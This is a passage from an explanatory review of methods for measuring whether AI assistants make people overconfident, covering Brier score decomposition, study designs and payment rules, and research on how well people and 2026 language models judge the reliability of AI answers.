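For the user who became surer but no more accurate, c is 5.4 because the log-odds rose from 0.41 to 2.20. This user's recalibrated judgments stay at 0.6 and 0.4. For the user whose accuracy rose to 70%, the recalibrated judgments change from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.3. Rescaling could not have produced this change, because it reflects better information about the statements.

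The recalibrated judgments also divide the change in score into the two amounts that a study of AI assistance wants to know. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, derived Murphy's terms as differences between scores: calibration error is the score of the stated probabilities minus the score of the recalibrated ones. For the user who went from 60% to 70% right:

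1. The original judgments, already calibrated, score 0.24.
2. The new judgments, after recalibration, score 0.21. The knowledge gained is worth 0.03.
3. The new judgments as the user stated them score 0.25. The inflated confidence costs 0.04.

A user can also gain knowledge without getting any more answers right. Suppose that after the help, the user says 0.9 or 0.1 for half of the statements and gets 70% of them right, and says 0.6 or 0.4 for the rest and gets 50% right. Overall accuracy is still 60%, but the resolution has doubled, from 0.01 to 0.02, because the user can now tell which answers deserve more confidence. The total score still worsens, from 0.24 to 0.255, because the user is overconfident in both halves.

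*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* used the test to find out whether novices had learned which blood cells deserved more certainty, or had only adjusted their certainty about all of them. Its participants judged different cells before and after, so the researchers could compare only the overall distribution of recalibrated judgments. They judged the result from a graph, without a statistical test. A study that repeats the same statements can compare the judgments one statement at a time. This would detect changes that the overall distribution can miss. If an AI corrects a user on some statements and misleads them on an equal number of others, the distribution could stay the same even though the user's beliefs are now quite different.

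### When equal resolution hides a difference

Resolution is the variance of the recalibrated judgments, so it reduces a whole distribution to one number. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* gives an example of what can get lost. Two judges assess a list on which half the statements are true, and both are perfectly calibrated:

- Judge A says 0% for a sixth of the statements, 50% for two thirds, and 100% for the remaining sixth.
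- Judge B says 21% for half of the statements and 79% for the other half.

Both judges have a resolution of 1/12, so their Brier scores are equal too. Suppose someone acts whenever the probability is above a threshold t, as in the umbrella example. Acting gains 1 − t if the statement is true and loses t if it is false, and doing nothing gains zero. At a threshold of 25%, someone using Judge A's probabilities gains an average of 0.292 per statement, compared with 0.269 using Judge B's. At a threshold of 50%, the average gain is 0.083 with Judge A's probabilities and 0.144 with Judge B's. Judge B's probabilities give the higher average gain at thresholds between about 32% and 68%, and Judge A's give the higher gain outside that range.

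In 1951, the statistician David Blackwell worked out the conditions under which one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision. When two sets of calibrated judgments on yes/no questions have the same average, the first is at least as good as the second exactly when it is a *mean-preserving spread* of the second, meaning that it can be made from the second by moving judgments further apart while keeping the average fixed. To check this, a researcher can plot each set's average gain against the threshold. If one curve is never below the other, that set is at least as good for every decision. If the curves cross, as they do for these two judges, the better set depends on the decision.

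In the worked example, the recalibrated judgments of 0.7 and 0.3 are a mean-preserving spread of 0.6 and 0.4. The knowledge this user gained therefore could not make any decision worse, as long as the user or someone else first corrected for the inflated confidence.

### Few answers and arbitrary groups

The examples so far have used exact frequencies, but real studies have to estimate them from perhaps twenty or forty answers per person. Ferro and Fricker (2012) showed that the usual calculation then overestimates calibration error and underestimates uncertainty, while resolution can be biased in either direction. They also proved that no decomposition can be completely free of bias.

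The bias arises because luck can only add to a perfectly calibrated person's calibration error. If such a person calls ten statements 70% likely, six or eight of them may be true by chance instead of seven, and either way the squared gap is above zero. If they use several levels of probability, the expected error from luck alone is the sum of p(1 − p) over those levels, divided by the total number of answers. With twenty answers spread over 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, this comes to 0.0425, which is as large as the calibration error of the user in the worked example who was overconfident by 20 points. With a hundred answers it falls to 0.0085.

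Comparing scores before and after the help doesn't remove this bias, because the AI may change how many levels people use. If the same person answered only 10% and 90% after the help and was still perfectly calibrated, the expected error from luck would drop from 0.0425 to 0.009, and their calibration would appear to improve when it hadn't. An AI that pushes people towards the ends of the scale could cause this kind of drop while inflating their confidence, and the drop would hide some of the inflation.

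Ferro and Fricker's correction estimates the contribution of luck and subtracts it. If a group has n answers and a share f of its statements are true, the group contributes f(1 − f) × n/(n − 1). The researcher adds up these contributions, leaving out groups with a single answer, divides by the total number of answers, and subtracts the result from the calibration error. A similar adjustment applies to resolution, and the total Brier score stays the same. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, tested the correction on simulated forecasts with known true values. With 250 forecasts at six levels, the usual method overestimated both calibration error and resolution by about 0.003, roughly a tenth of their true size. After the correction, the average errors were about −0.001 and −0.0003. But the corrected values can be impossible, such as a calibration error below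 zero, and Siegert suggests a further adjustment to prevent this.

The result also depends on how answers are grouped. If people can type any number, many of their answers will be unique. Giving every answer its own group would make the formula useless, since each group's frequency would be 0 or 1 and resolution would always be at its maximum. So researchers combine nearby probabilities into bins, such as 0 to 20% and 20% to 40%. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted 86 of the Niamey forecasts with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins, and got three very different pictures of how well calibrated the forecasts were. Binning can also stop the three terms from adding up to the Brier score. Another problem is that people tend to give round numbers, so many answers land exactly on the edge between two bins. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* calculated everything twice, with edge cases going into the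 lower bin and then into the upper one, and averaged the results.

The CORP method of Dimitriadis and colleagues lets the data choose the bins. It assumes that a higher stated probability should never go with a lower true frequency, and it works like this:

1. Sort the judgments from the lowest probability to the highest.
2. Wherever the frequency falls from one judgment or group to the next, merge the two and use their combined frequency.
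3. Repeat until the frequency never falls.

Suppose someone gives 55%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% to five statements, which turn out to be true, false, false, true and true. The first three merge into a group with a frequency of one third, and the last two have a frequency of 1. These frequencies are the recalibrated probabilities. The researcher then scores the original probabilities, the recalibrated ones, and a constant forecast equal to the overall frequency, and gets calibration error and discrimination from the differences. The parts add up exactly and are never negative, and the method works with any proper score.

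CORP gives the same result as Murphy's formula applied to each distinct probability when the frequencies rise with the stated probabilities, and a more sensible result when they don't. For the misled user who said 0.9 or 0.1 and was right 20% of the time, CORP merges both probabilities into one group with a frequency of 50%. This gives a discrimination of zero and a calibration error of 0.40, compared with 0.09 and 0.49 under Murphy's formula.

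CORP does not solve the problem of small samples. In the five-answer example, it recalibrates 80% and 90% to certainty from only two statements. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts through decomposition* warns that recalibrating and scoring on the same answers gives too optimistic an estimate of the score that recalibration could achieve. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore add bands to their graphs to show how far the curve would vary by chance if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated. The bands assume that the cases are independent or at least interchangeable, which is doubtful when a study pools many answers from each of many users.

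Another drawback of pooling is that one user's overconfidence can cancel another's underconfidence. Calculating everything separately for each person avoids this but leaves few answers per calculation, and *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* notes that estimating one person's miscalibration often takes a hundred judgments or more. The study collected that many from each person and also fitted the linear-in-log-odds curve to all participants at once, which gives each person their own α but pulls unusual values towards the group's average. With only twenty questions per person, a model of this kind is probably the best way to estimate how much confidence was inflated. The average Brier score doesn't have this small-sample bias, so the researcher can still calculate it for each person directly.

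## How should judgments be collected before and after the assistance?

A user's Brier score may change between two rounds of judgments because of the AI, because the user answered again, or because of how the researcher asked the questions. Good study design rules out the last two explanations.

### Three designs

In *two-stage elicitation*, the procedure outlined in the first section, participants answer the same questions before and after seeing the AI's output. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) used it in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, with 377 people and the 160 photographs of faces from the study by Caplin and colleagues. (A DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces a piece of information, here the AI's advice.) Participants judged how likely it was that the person pictured was over 21, saw the message "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and then judged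 the same face again. This produced 60,252 pairs of judgments, so the researchers could see which judgments changed and by how much.

Several things besides the AI can affect the second answer:

- **Anchoring on the first answer.** Someone who has just said 80% may stay close to it. The AI's influence then looks smaller than it would be for a user who consults the AI before forming an opinion.
- **Thinking twice.** A second look at a question can improve an answer without any help.
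- **Wanting to please the researcher.** People who get the same question again, straight after a message from an AI, may guess that the researcher expects a change. The message in Kovach and colleagues' study therefore reminded them that they could change their answer but didn't have to.
- **Regression to the mean.** Unusually high or low answers tend to be less extreme the next time.

Regression to the mean is easy to mistake for an effect of the AI. Suppose a user is about 70% sure of every answer, but each time they rate their confidence, they set the slider at random to 55% or 85%. If the researcher asks for a second rating, the answers first rated 85% will average 70%, and so will those first rated 55%. It would look as if the AI had lowered the high ratings and raised the low ones, even if it had done nothing.

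Anchoring can hide this. When the AI agreed with people who were already at least 90% sure that someone was over 21, their answers moved by less than one percentage point on average. Most probably submitted the same number again.

In *random assignment*, one group gets the AI and another doesn't, and each person answers each question once. Nobody has a first answer to stick to, and the difference between the groups' scores estimates the effect of having the AI. But the researcher never sees a judgment change, so they can't easily tell whether the AI made everyone slightly surer or made a few people certain. This design also needs more participants because people differ widely in skill and confidence, which adds noise to the comparison.

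With *alternating blocks*, the same person answers some questions with the AI and some without. Caplin and colleagues combined this with random assignment. Of eight blocks of photographs, 493 people saw the AI's estimates in blocks 2, 3, 5 and 8, and 239 people never saw them. The aided and unaided blocks have the same average position, 4.5, so a steady decline from tiredness would affect both equally. The aided blocks contained different photographs, which could have been easier or harder, but researchers can correct for this because the group without AI judged both sets.

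Alternating aided and unaided blocks cannot remove carry-over, because people may learn something from the AI and use it in the next unaided block, as some of the novices in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* did after the researchers took the AI away. This makes the unaided blocks resemble the aided ones, so the AI's effect looks smaller than it is. The first block in Caplin and colleagues' study avoids this problem because participants completed it before they knew an AI was coming.

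Two-stage elicitation is the best of the three for finding inflated confidence because it shows whether and how each judgment changed, but it needs a control group.

### Why the control group should answer twice

Everyone in Kovach and colleagues' experiment saw the AI's recommendations. That suited their purpose, which was to compare responses to different recommendations, but it leaves open how the second answers would have differed from the first without any AI. To find out, a researcher can randomly assign some people to answer twice with no AI in between. The AI's effect on the Brier score is then the *difference-in-differences*:

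effect = (AI group after − AI group before) − (control group after − control group before)

A positive result means that the AI made the score worse. Here is an invented example in which half the statements are true:

| | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI group, before | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.240 |
| AI group, after | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.255 |
| Control group, before | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.240 |
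| Control group, after | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.230 |
| Difference-in-differences | +0.030 | +0.005 | +0.025 |

The AI group's score worsened by 0.015. But the control group's score improved by 0.010 just from answering again, so the AI worsened the score by 0.025. Half of the AI group's gain in resolution also came from answering again.

With data on individual judgments, the researcher can get the same estimate from a regression:

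score = a + b × AI + c × after + d × (AI × after) + person + question + error

"AI" is 1 for people in the AI group and 0 for the rest, and "after" is 1 for second answers and 0 for first ones. The effect is d. The terms for person and question adjust for differences in how well people judge and how hard the questions are.

The estimate assumes that both groups' scores would have changed by the same amount without the AI. Random assignment makes this true on average. If people choose whether to use the AI, the assumption may well be false, because those who choose it may have been about to reconsider anyway.

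*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* shows how a comparison group can change a conclusion. One group saw the AI's cautious probabilities, and another saw only its verdicts, "cancer" or "not cancer". Resolution rose by 0.010 in the first group (95% interval 0.004 to 0.017), but this was only 0.006 more than in the second group (−0.003 to 0.014), so the rise may not reflect a gain in knowledge. It could easily have come from practice, and it could also have come from the bonus, which depended only on the final round. Calibration error, however, improved by 0.021 more in the first group than in the second (0.008 to 0.034). Since both groups saw an AI's output, these figures compare two ways of displaying it and don't measure the effect of having an AI at all.

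A control group that does nothing between its two answers doesn't control for participants' wish to please the researchers, because only the AI group gets a hint about what the study is testing. One remedy is to have some participants talk with the same assistant about something unrelated.

### Paying people to report what they believe

Researchers often pay for accurate probabilities so that people will think carefully and answer honestly. The obvious method is to pay more for a better Brier score. This works for people who care only about their average earnings, but cautious people can do better by reporting a probability closer to 50% than they believe, which narrows the gap between what they earn if they are right and if they are wrong. For example, if the payment is $8 × (1 − squared error), someone whose satisfaction grows with the square root of the payment and who believes a statement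 is 80% likely does best by reporting about 74%.

Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, solve this problem by paying a fixed prize and letting the score determine the chance of winning it:

1. The person states a probability.
2. The researcher calculates the squared error from the true answer.
3. A computer draws a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
4. The person wins the prize if the squared error is smaller than that number.

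The chance of winning is therefore 1 minus the squared error. If winning is worth W to the person and losing is worth L, their expected utility is

L + (W − L) × chance of winning

Attitudes to risk can change W and L, but as long as W is larger than L, the honest report is best because it gives the highest chance of winning. Someone who believes a statement is 80% likely to be true and reports 80% has a 96% chance of winning if it is true and a 36% chance if it is false, or 84% overall. Reporting 70% would change those chances to 91% and 51%, or 83% overall.

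The rule fails when people have a personal stake in the answer. Hossain and Okui (2010) cite a proof, in the working-paper version of *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, that no scoring rule can recover such a person's belief unless the researcher knows their utility function completely. This matters little for quiz questions, but it could matter in a study that asks investors about their own shares.

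### When explaining the rule makes answers worse

In theory, people should answer more honestly once they understand the binarized rule. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested this with students in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*. A computer picked a red or a blue urn, and the researchers told the students the chance that it was red, for example 8 in 10, then asked them to report that chance. The researchers counted any other number as a false report.

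| What students learned about the payment | False reports, all questions | False reports when the chance wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty gives the best chance of winning | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| The same, with a short verbal description of the rule | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Full details, with the chances of winning for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| Full details and a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |

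When students had full details, their false reports leaned towards 50%. They could see that reporting 70% instead of 80% would raise their chance of winning from 36% to 51% in the unlucky case and lower it only slightly in the lucky one. Their overall chance of winning would fall by one percentage point. Some students wrote that they had stayed at 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize. In another version, students started with no details and saw their chances of winning after each round, and the share of false reports rose from about 22% to 34% over the session.

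Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the pull towards the centre. They did not test new people, so this only checks the original analysis.

The pull towards 50% is a particular problem for a study of inflated confidence because it hides part of the inflation. For chances of 20% and 80%, Danz and colleagues estimated that students' reports moved about 29% of the way to the centre. If the same proportion applied at every confidence level, a user whose real confidence rose from 60% to 90% would report a rise from 57% to 78%, which is 21 points instead of 30. A control group wouldn't fix this, since the pull also shrinks the difference between the groups. Danz and colleagues saw the problem when they repeated a well-known experiment on competition. Men were 15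 points more confident of winning than women when participants had no details of the payment rule. With full details, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant.

In response, later experiments gave participants less explanation of the payment formula. Caplin and colleagues gave few details and told participants that honest reporting maximized their chance of the bonus. Kovach and colleagues did the same and offered the details after the experiment. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about this solution because incentives are supposed to work by people responding to them. If people answer better when they know less about the payment, the formula itself probably does little to keep them honest.

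Complicated payments for accuracy may not be worth using online. In *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared the binarized rule, another incentive scheme and a plain question with no reward for accuracy. Both incentive schemes took significantly more mental effort than the plain question. According to a summary of the study, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, the binarized rule performed poorly even among people who were good with numbers, and the plain question may be at least as accurate.

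### What participants need to know

Hullman and colleagues argue that an experiment can't show that people reasoned badly unless it gave them enough information to reason well. Participants need to know three things:

- **The decision problem:** what might be true, and which responses they can give.
- **The prior:** how common each possibility is. They also need some idea of how the AI's output relates to the truth, unless the output already gives them the right probability.
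- **The scoring rule:** what counts as a good response.

Hullman and colleagues describe an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights. Participants see an AI's prediction of whether each flight will be late and its "confidence", and lose 50 cents for each bad decision. The researchers find that people follow wrong predictions more often when the AI explains itself, and conclude that explanations cause overreliance. But nobody told the participants how often flights are late or exactly what "confidence" meant, so even an ideal reasoner couldn't have worked out when to follow the AI. Hullman and colleagues also reviewed 46 real studies of AI-assisted decisions and found that 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of those 39 had given participants enough information in at least one condition.

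A study can report that people's Brier scores got worse even if it didn't tell them the base rate, but it needs to have told them before it can call the change a failure of reasoning. Caplin and colleagues told participants that half of the people in the photographs were over 21, while Kovach and colleagues deliberately withheld this information. A participant in the second study who gave high probabilities too often might reasonably have assumed that most of the people were over 21.

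Hullman and colleagues also say that researchers should use the same scoring rule to pay participants and to evaluate them. If a study pays for each right answer but grades confidence with the Brier score, participants earn the same when they exaggerate their confidence, so they may not report what they believe. It is still safe to pay with one proper scoring rule and evaluate with another.

People making probability judgments need to know only that honesty gives them the best chance of winning, so telling them the scoring rule need not conflict with the results of Danz and colleagues, although it seems to. The researcher can add the short verbal description that Danz and colleagues tested. The computer draws two random numbers, and people win if the statement is true and their probability is above the smaller number, or if it is false and their probability is below the larger one. This gives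 exactly the same chances of winning as the binarized rule, without a table of payoffs.

### Choosing and asking the questions

The questions must have known, clear-cut answers. Caplin and colleagues used photographs of people aged 16 to 19 or 23 to 26, so that a small error in the recorded age couldn't turn a right answer into a wrong one. They also ran two pilots with 100 people each and chose photographs that drew a wide range of probabilities. The AI beat the average participant but not the best one. If the AI is always right, the best policy is to always agree with it, and the study can't detect misplaced trust.

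People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and less overconfident, or even underconfident, on easy ones, which psychologists call the *hard-easy effect*. If the second round is harder than the first, people will look more overconfident whatever the AI does. Asking the same questions twice avoids this, although an AI that supplies good answers still makes the questions easier in effect. Researchers should include questions of varying difficulty and report results for hard and easy ones separately. They should measure difficulty in a pilot, because sorting questions by participants' own first answers would bring back regression to the mean.

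Both face studies used a slider with no starting position, since a marker at 50% would suggest an answer. If the slider still shows the first answer when people respond again after the assistance, leaving it alone takes no effort, and the study will probably underestimate how much their beliefs changed. A blank slider makes them think again but adds random variation.

Participants in both face studies judged 160 photographs, which was feasible because each judgment took seconds. In Kovach and colleagues' study, the median first answer came after four seconds. A conversation takes minutes, so participants in a chat study may answer only 10 or 20 questions each, and the study will need many more people.

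Recruiting more people can't make up for using too few questions. Suppose the AI's effect on the Brier score varies across questions with a standard deviation of 0.05. If everyone answers the same 20 questions, the average effect has a standard error of at least 0.011, however many people take part. If each person instead gets 20 questions drawn at random from a pool of 200, the error due to the choice of questions falls to about 0.004.

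Answers from the same person resemble each other, and so do answers to the same question, so the analysis has to account for both. Kovach and colleagues clustered their standard errors by person and by photograph. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* used a multilevel model with terms for person and question. Treating 6,000 answers from 300 people to 20 questions as independent observations would make the results look far more certain than they are.

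### Asking during the conversation

Measuring someone's confidence only before and after a long conversation may miss a rise and fall in between. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people how much they agreed with a claim before talking to a language model that was trying to change their mind, after each of its messages, and after the conversation. In one analysis of 84 people, about half barely changed their answers, while the rest shifted a lot early on and then moved partway back. The clustering method produces groups whether or not people fall into distinct types, so the early peak is more informative than the even split.

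A control group rated one claim, such as "Social media are making people stupid", while discussing another, such as whether dogs are better than cats. This shows how much ratings change when people chat and rate a claim repeatedly without hearing any arguments about it.

The same method could track confidence in a study of calibration, but the question would have to change. Moore and colleagues asked people how much they agreed with each claim on a scale from 0 to 100, not how likely it was to be true. Many of the claims also have no known answer, so a Brier score couldn't be calculated for them. Repeated questions may also affect people's judgments by making them reflect when they normally wouldn't. A researcher can measure this effect by asking only half of the participants during the conversation and comparing the two groups' final answers.

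### A sample protocol for a chat assistant

The following example plan is for measuring whether a chat assistant makes people too sure about factual statements. Nobody has tested the plan as a whole.

1. **Prepare the statements.** Collect 200 statements with well-documented answers, half of them true. Ask 100 people to judge them without help, and put each one to the assistant several times. Keep a range of difficulty, including statements that the assistant often gets wrong.
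2. **Recruit and assign.** Recruit 1,200 people, give each of them 12 statements drawn at random, and randomly assign them to four groups of 300:
   - *Assistant:* judge, discuss each statement with the assistant, judge again.
   - *Second look:* judge, think about each statement for the same length of time without help, judge again.
   - *Unrelated chat:* judge, talk to the assistant about something else, judge again.
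   - *Assistant first:* discuss each statement with the assistant before giving any probability.
3. **Give instructions.** Tell everyone that half of the statements in the pool are true, that all their answers are equally likely to count for the bonus, and that honest answers give the best chance of winning it. Include the short description with two random numbers. Tell people about the assistant, and how accurate it was in the pilot, only when they are about to use it.
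4. **Collect the first judgments.** Ask "How likely is it that this statement is true?", with a blank slider from 0% to 100%. The assistant-first group skips this step.
5. **Provide the help.** Allow two minutes per statement. For a random half of the assistant group, repeat the question after each of the assistant's replies.
6. **Collect the second judgments.** Use the same wording and another blank slider, without showing the first answer. Leave the conversation on the screen, since the study is about people who still have the help in front of them.
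7. **Pay.** Pick one statement and one of the person's before or after answers at random, and use the binarized rule to decide whether they win $6.
8. **Analyse.** The main result is the difference-in-differences in Brier score between the assistant group and the second-look group. Report it for calibration error and resolution as well, with terms for person and statement. Compare the final answers of the assistant and assistant-first groups to see whether committing to a first answer made a difference. Settle all of this before collecting data, along with the rules for excluding participants and a cap of 1% and 99% for the log score.

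The number of participants depends on guesses about how much changes in score vary, which should be replaced with estimates from a pilot. Suppose the change in score on a single statement has a standard deviation of 0.25, and the average change has a standard deviation of 0.05 between people and 0.05 between statements. The main estimate would have a margin of error of about ±0.016. This is small enough to detect the effect of 0.025 in the invented example above, but detecting a much smaller effect would require a larger study.

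## How much confidence do people draw from an AI's explanation?

Chat assistants usually give an answer and an explanation, but no figure for how likely the answer is to be right, so people have to judge that from the text. Steyvers and colleagues tested how well people do this and showed how the wording and length of an explanation affect their confidence.

### What the model knows and what readers infer

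The researchers needed two probabilities that each AI answer was correct, the model's and the reader's. They took the model's from its *token probabilities*, which are the probabilities a language model gives to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) as it produces text. For multiple-choice questions, they rescaled the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D to add up to 1. If C was highest at 0.46, the model's answer was C and its confidence was 46%. For trivia questions, the model answered freely, and the researchers then asked it whether its answer was true or false. Its confidence was the probability of "true", rescaled so that "true" and "false" added up to 1.

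OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level. GPT-4o mini, which the paper calls GPT-4o, answered the trivia. For each model, the researchers picked about 350 questions, spread roughly evenly across the model's confidence levels.

The 301 participants, recruited online in the United States, each judged 40 answers. They saw the question and the model's explanation, but not the model's token probabilities, and estimated the chance that the model's answer was right. On the multiple-choice questions, they then chose their own answer. In the first set of experiments, 122 of the participants read the models' default explanations.

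Steyvers and colleagues compared readers with models in two ways:

- **Calibration gap:** how much further people's probabilities are from the model's real accuracy than the model's own probabilities are. They measured this with expected calibration error (lower is better).
- **Discrimination gap:** how much worse people are than the model at giving higher probabilities to its right answers than to its wrong ones. They measured this with AUC (higher is better, and 0.5 is guessing).

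| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question | Multiple choice | Multiple choice | Trivia |
| Calibration error: model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error: people, default text | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error: people, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUC: model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC: people, default text | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
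| AUC: people, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

(The rows for matched wording come from a later experiment, described below.)

With the default explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling the models' right answers from their wrong ones. The models' token probabilities distinguished them much better, so they contained useful information about reliability that readers didn't get from the text. On the multiple-choice questions, people were also badly calibrated, mostly because they overestimated the models' accuracy. On the trivia questions, the calibration gap was only 0.024.

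The choice of questions may explain part of the calibration gap. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions right, but only 63% of the ones participants saw, because the researchers had deliberately included many on which it had low confidence. A participant who expected the usual 85% would have been 22 points too confident even if the explanations hadn't misled them. The discrimination gap is more convincing evidence, since raising every probability by the same amount doesn't change the AUC.

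People who thought they knew a subject did not do clearly better. With GPT-3.5, participants who rated their expertise in a topic above 50% had an AUC of 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Calibration error was almost the same in both groups.

### How certainty and length affect readers

In the second set of experiments, 179 people read explanations in nine styles. The researchers prompted the models to write "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" in explanations of three lengths. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest had about nine words, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". The style of an explanation didn't depend on the model's actual confidence.

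With all three models, readers thought an answer more likely to be right when its explanation sounded surer. They also gave higher probabilities to answers with long explanations than to those with short ones, and the lowest to those with nine-word versions. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word ones, and a statistical test gave moderate evidence of no difference.

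The researchers asked the models to explain why they weren't sure, which could change the argument as well as the tone. One short explanation began by doubting answer A and ended by saying that the correct answer was D. Some of the effect of "not sure" may therefore come from weaker or contradictory arguments.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

If readers respond to "I am not sure", a model could reserve those words for answers with low token probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of this by filtering the judgments they had already collected. For GPT-3.5, they kept only the judgments of "not sure" explanations when the model's confidence was at most 65%, of "somewhat sure" explanations when it was between 65% and 75%, and of "sure" explanations when it was higher. These judgments were better calibrated and discriminated better than those of people who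 had read the default explanations, as the table shows.

This was a simulation, and nobody in the study used an assistant whose wording consistently matched its confidence. People who used one might learn to rely on its hedges, which would make the benefit larger, or they might stop noticing them.

The researchers also chose the thresholds that gave the best results on the same data, so the improvement looks larger than it would on new data. For GPT-3.5, the AUC averaged 0.649 and the calibration error 0.203 across all the thresholds they tried. Both are still better than with default explanations, but the improvement is a little over half as large as with the best thresholds.

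The matched judgments also included many short explanations, which lower confidence by themselves, but this probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. In a further experiment with 81 people, the models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure, without any instruction about length, and matching gave similar results.

Matching didn't improve people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Most participants knew little about the subjects, so recognising that the AI might be wrong didn't help them find the right answer. If an AI's answer has a 40% chance of being correct and the other three options have 20% each, a reader who understands this perfectly should still choose the AI's answer. On questions where participants overruled the AI, they were right 33% of the time and the AI was right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer has only a 40% chance of being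 correct is more useful to someone who can look it up or ask an expert.

Participants gave no judgment before reading the explanation, so the study can't show how much the AI changed their minds. It also used models that are now several generations old.

### How well do 2026 models state their own confidence?

Matching an explanation's wording to the model's confidence helps only if that confidence predicts the model's accuracy. Companies often don't let outsiders see the token probabilities of their leading models, so researchers prompt the models to give their confidence as a number.

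The training that turns a language model into an assistant tends to make its confidence less accurate. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six openly available models before and after this training. With the usual chat format, the trained versions scored about 5 percentage points higher on MMLU, but their expected calibration error was about 0.16 higher on average. The models' confidence in an answer was also higher when it appeared as their own than when the same answer appeared as the user's, by an average of 16 to 27 points depending on the measure of confidence.

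Models also show the hard-easy effect that psychologists found in people. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on a range of tasks. The models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles but mostly underconfident on easier science and reading questions. In one test, which the researchers designed, models guessed the age at which a person would die and stated the chance that the guess was close. The true chance came from official life tables. When a guess had to be within a year, the models were 34% confident on average, but the true chance was about 10%.

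Newer models vary widely in how reliable their stated confidence is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 four-choice questions and graded their stated confidence with the Brier score. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model released around the same time, scored 0.367. Five of the models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence.

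ConfidenceBench treats the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but the score also depends on how many questions a model gets right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% right, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence in every answer. The one human tester, who had internet access and a minute per question, got 70.5% right and would have scored 0.208 by stating 70.5% every time. The tester scored 0.105, almost the same as Gemini, so the tester's stated confidence improved the score more than Gemini's did, even though Gemini knew more answers. This is probably weak evidence about people in general, because it comes from one person and nobody could answer a quarter of the questions without having seen a particular object or event.

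The same model can be well calibrated on one task and badly calibrated on another. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in 2026, is a good example:

- **Spotting AI-generated portraits.** Its average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, according to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026). Some of the other models in the study were overconfident by more than 20 points.
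- **Answering questions as an agent.** It stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, according to *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026). Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the ordinary questions and slightly overconfident when the evidence was buried.
- **Solving open problems in mathematics.** The Ultra version gave itself a 62% chance on average of resolving each of 87 conjectures, and resolved nine of them, or 10%.

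The mathematics result comes from *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026). The model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by assigning 50% to every problem. Its probabilities still distinguished somewhat between the problems it resolved and those it didn't, with an AUC of 0.714. It resolved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. The model had picked the problems itself, keeping only those to which it gave at least an even chance. Selecting problems this way tends to favor those whose chances were overestimated, so the result probably exaggerates how overconfident the model would be on problems that someone else chose.

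A model's stated confidence may also reflect something other than its chance of being right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that the confidence models express in words or numbers is usually a better predictor of whether they will decline to answer than of whether their answer is correct. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a test of guessing authors' ages, the stated confidence of five out of six leading models either carried no information about whether they were right or tended to be higher when they were wrong, but this was a single narrow task.

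A model's calibration also depends on how researchers prompt it. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reduced calibration error in every model it tested, old and new, by changing the prompt. The newer models' verdicts were also more consistent with their stated confidence, though consistent verdicts can still be wrong.

If an assistant turned GPT-5.6 Sol's stated numbers into phrases such as "I am sure", the phrases would be fairly trustworthy for portraits but misleading for the agent questions. A user could not easily tell which kind of task they had.

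### Do tone and length still matter?

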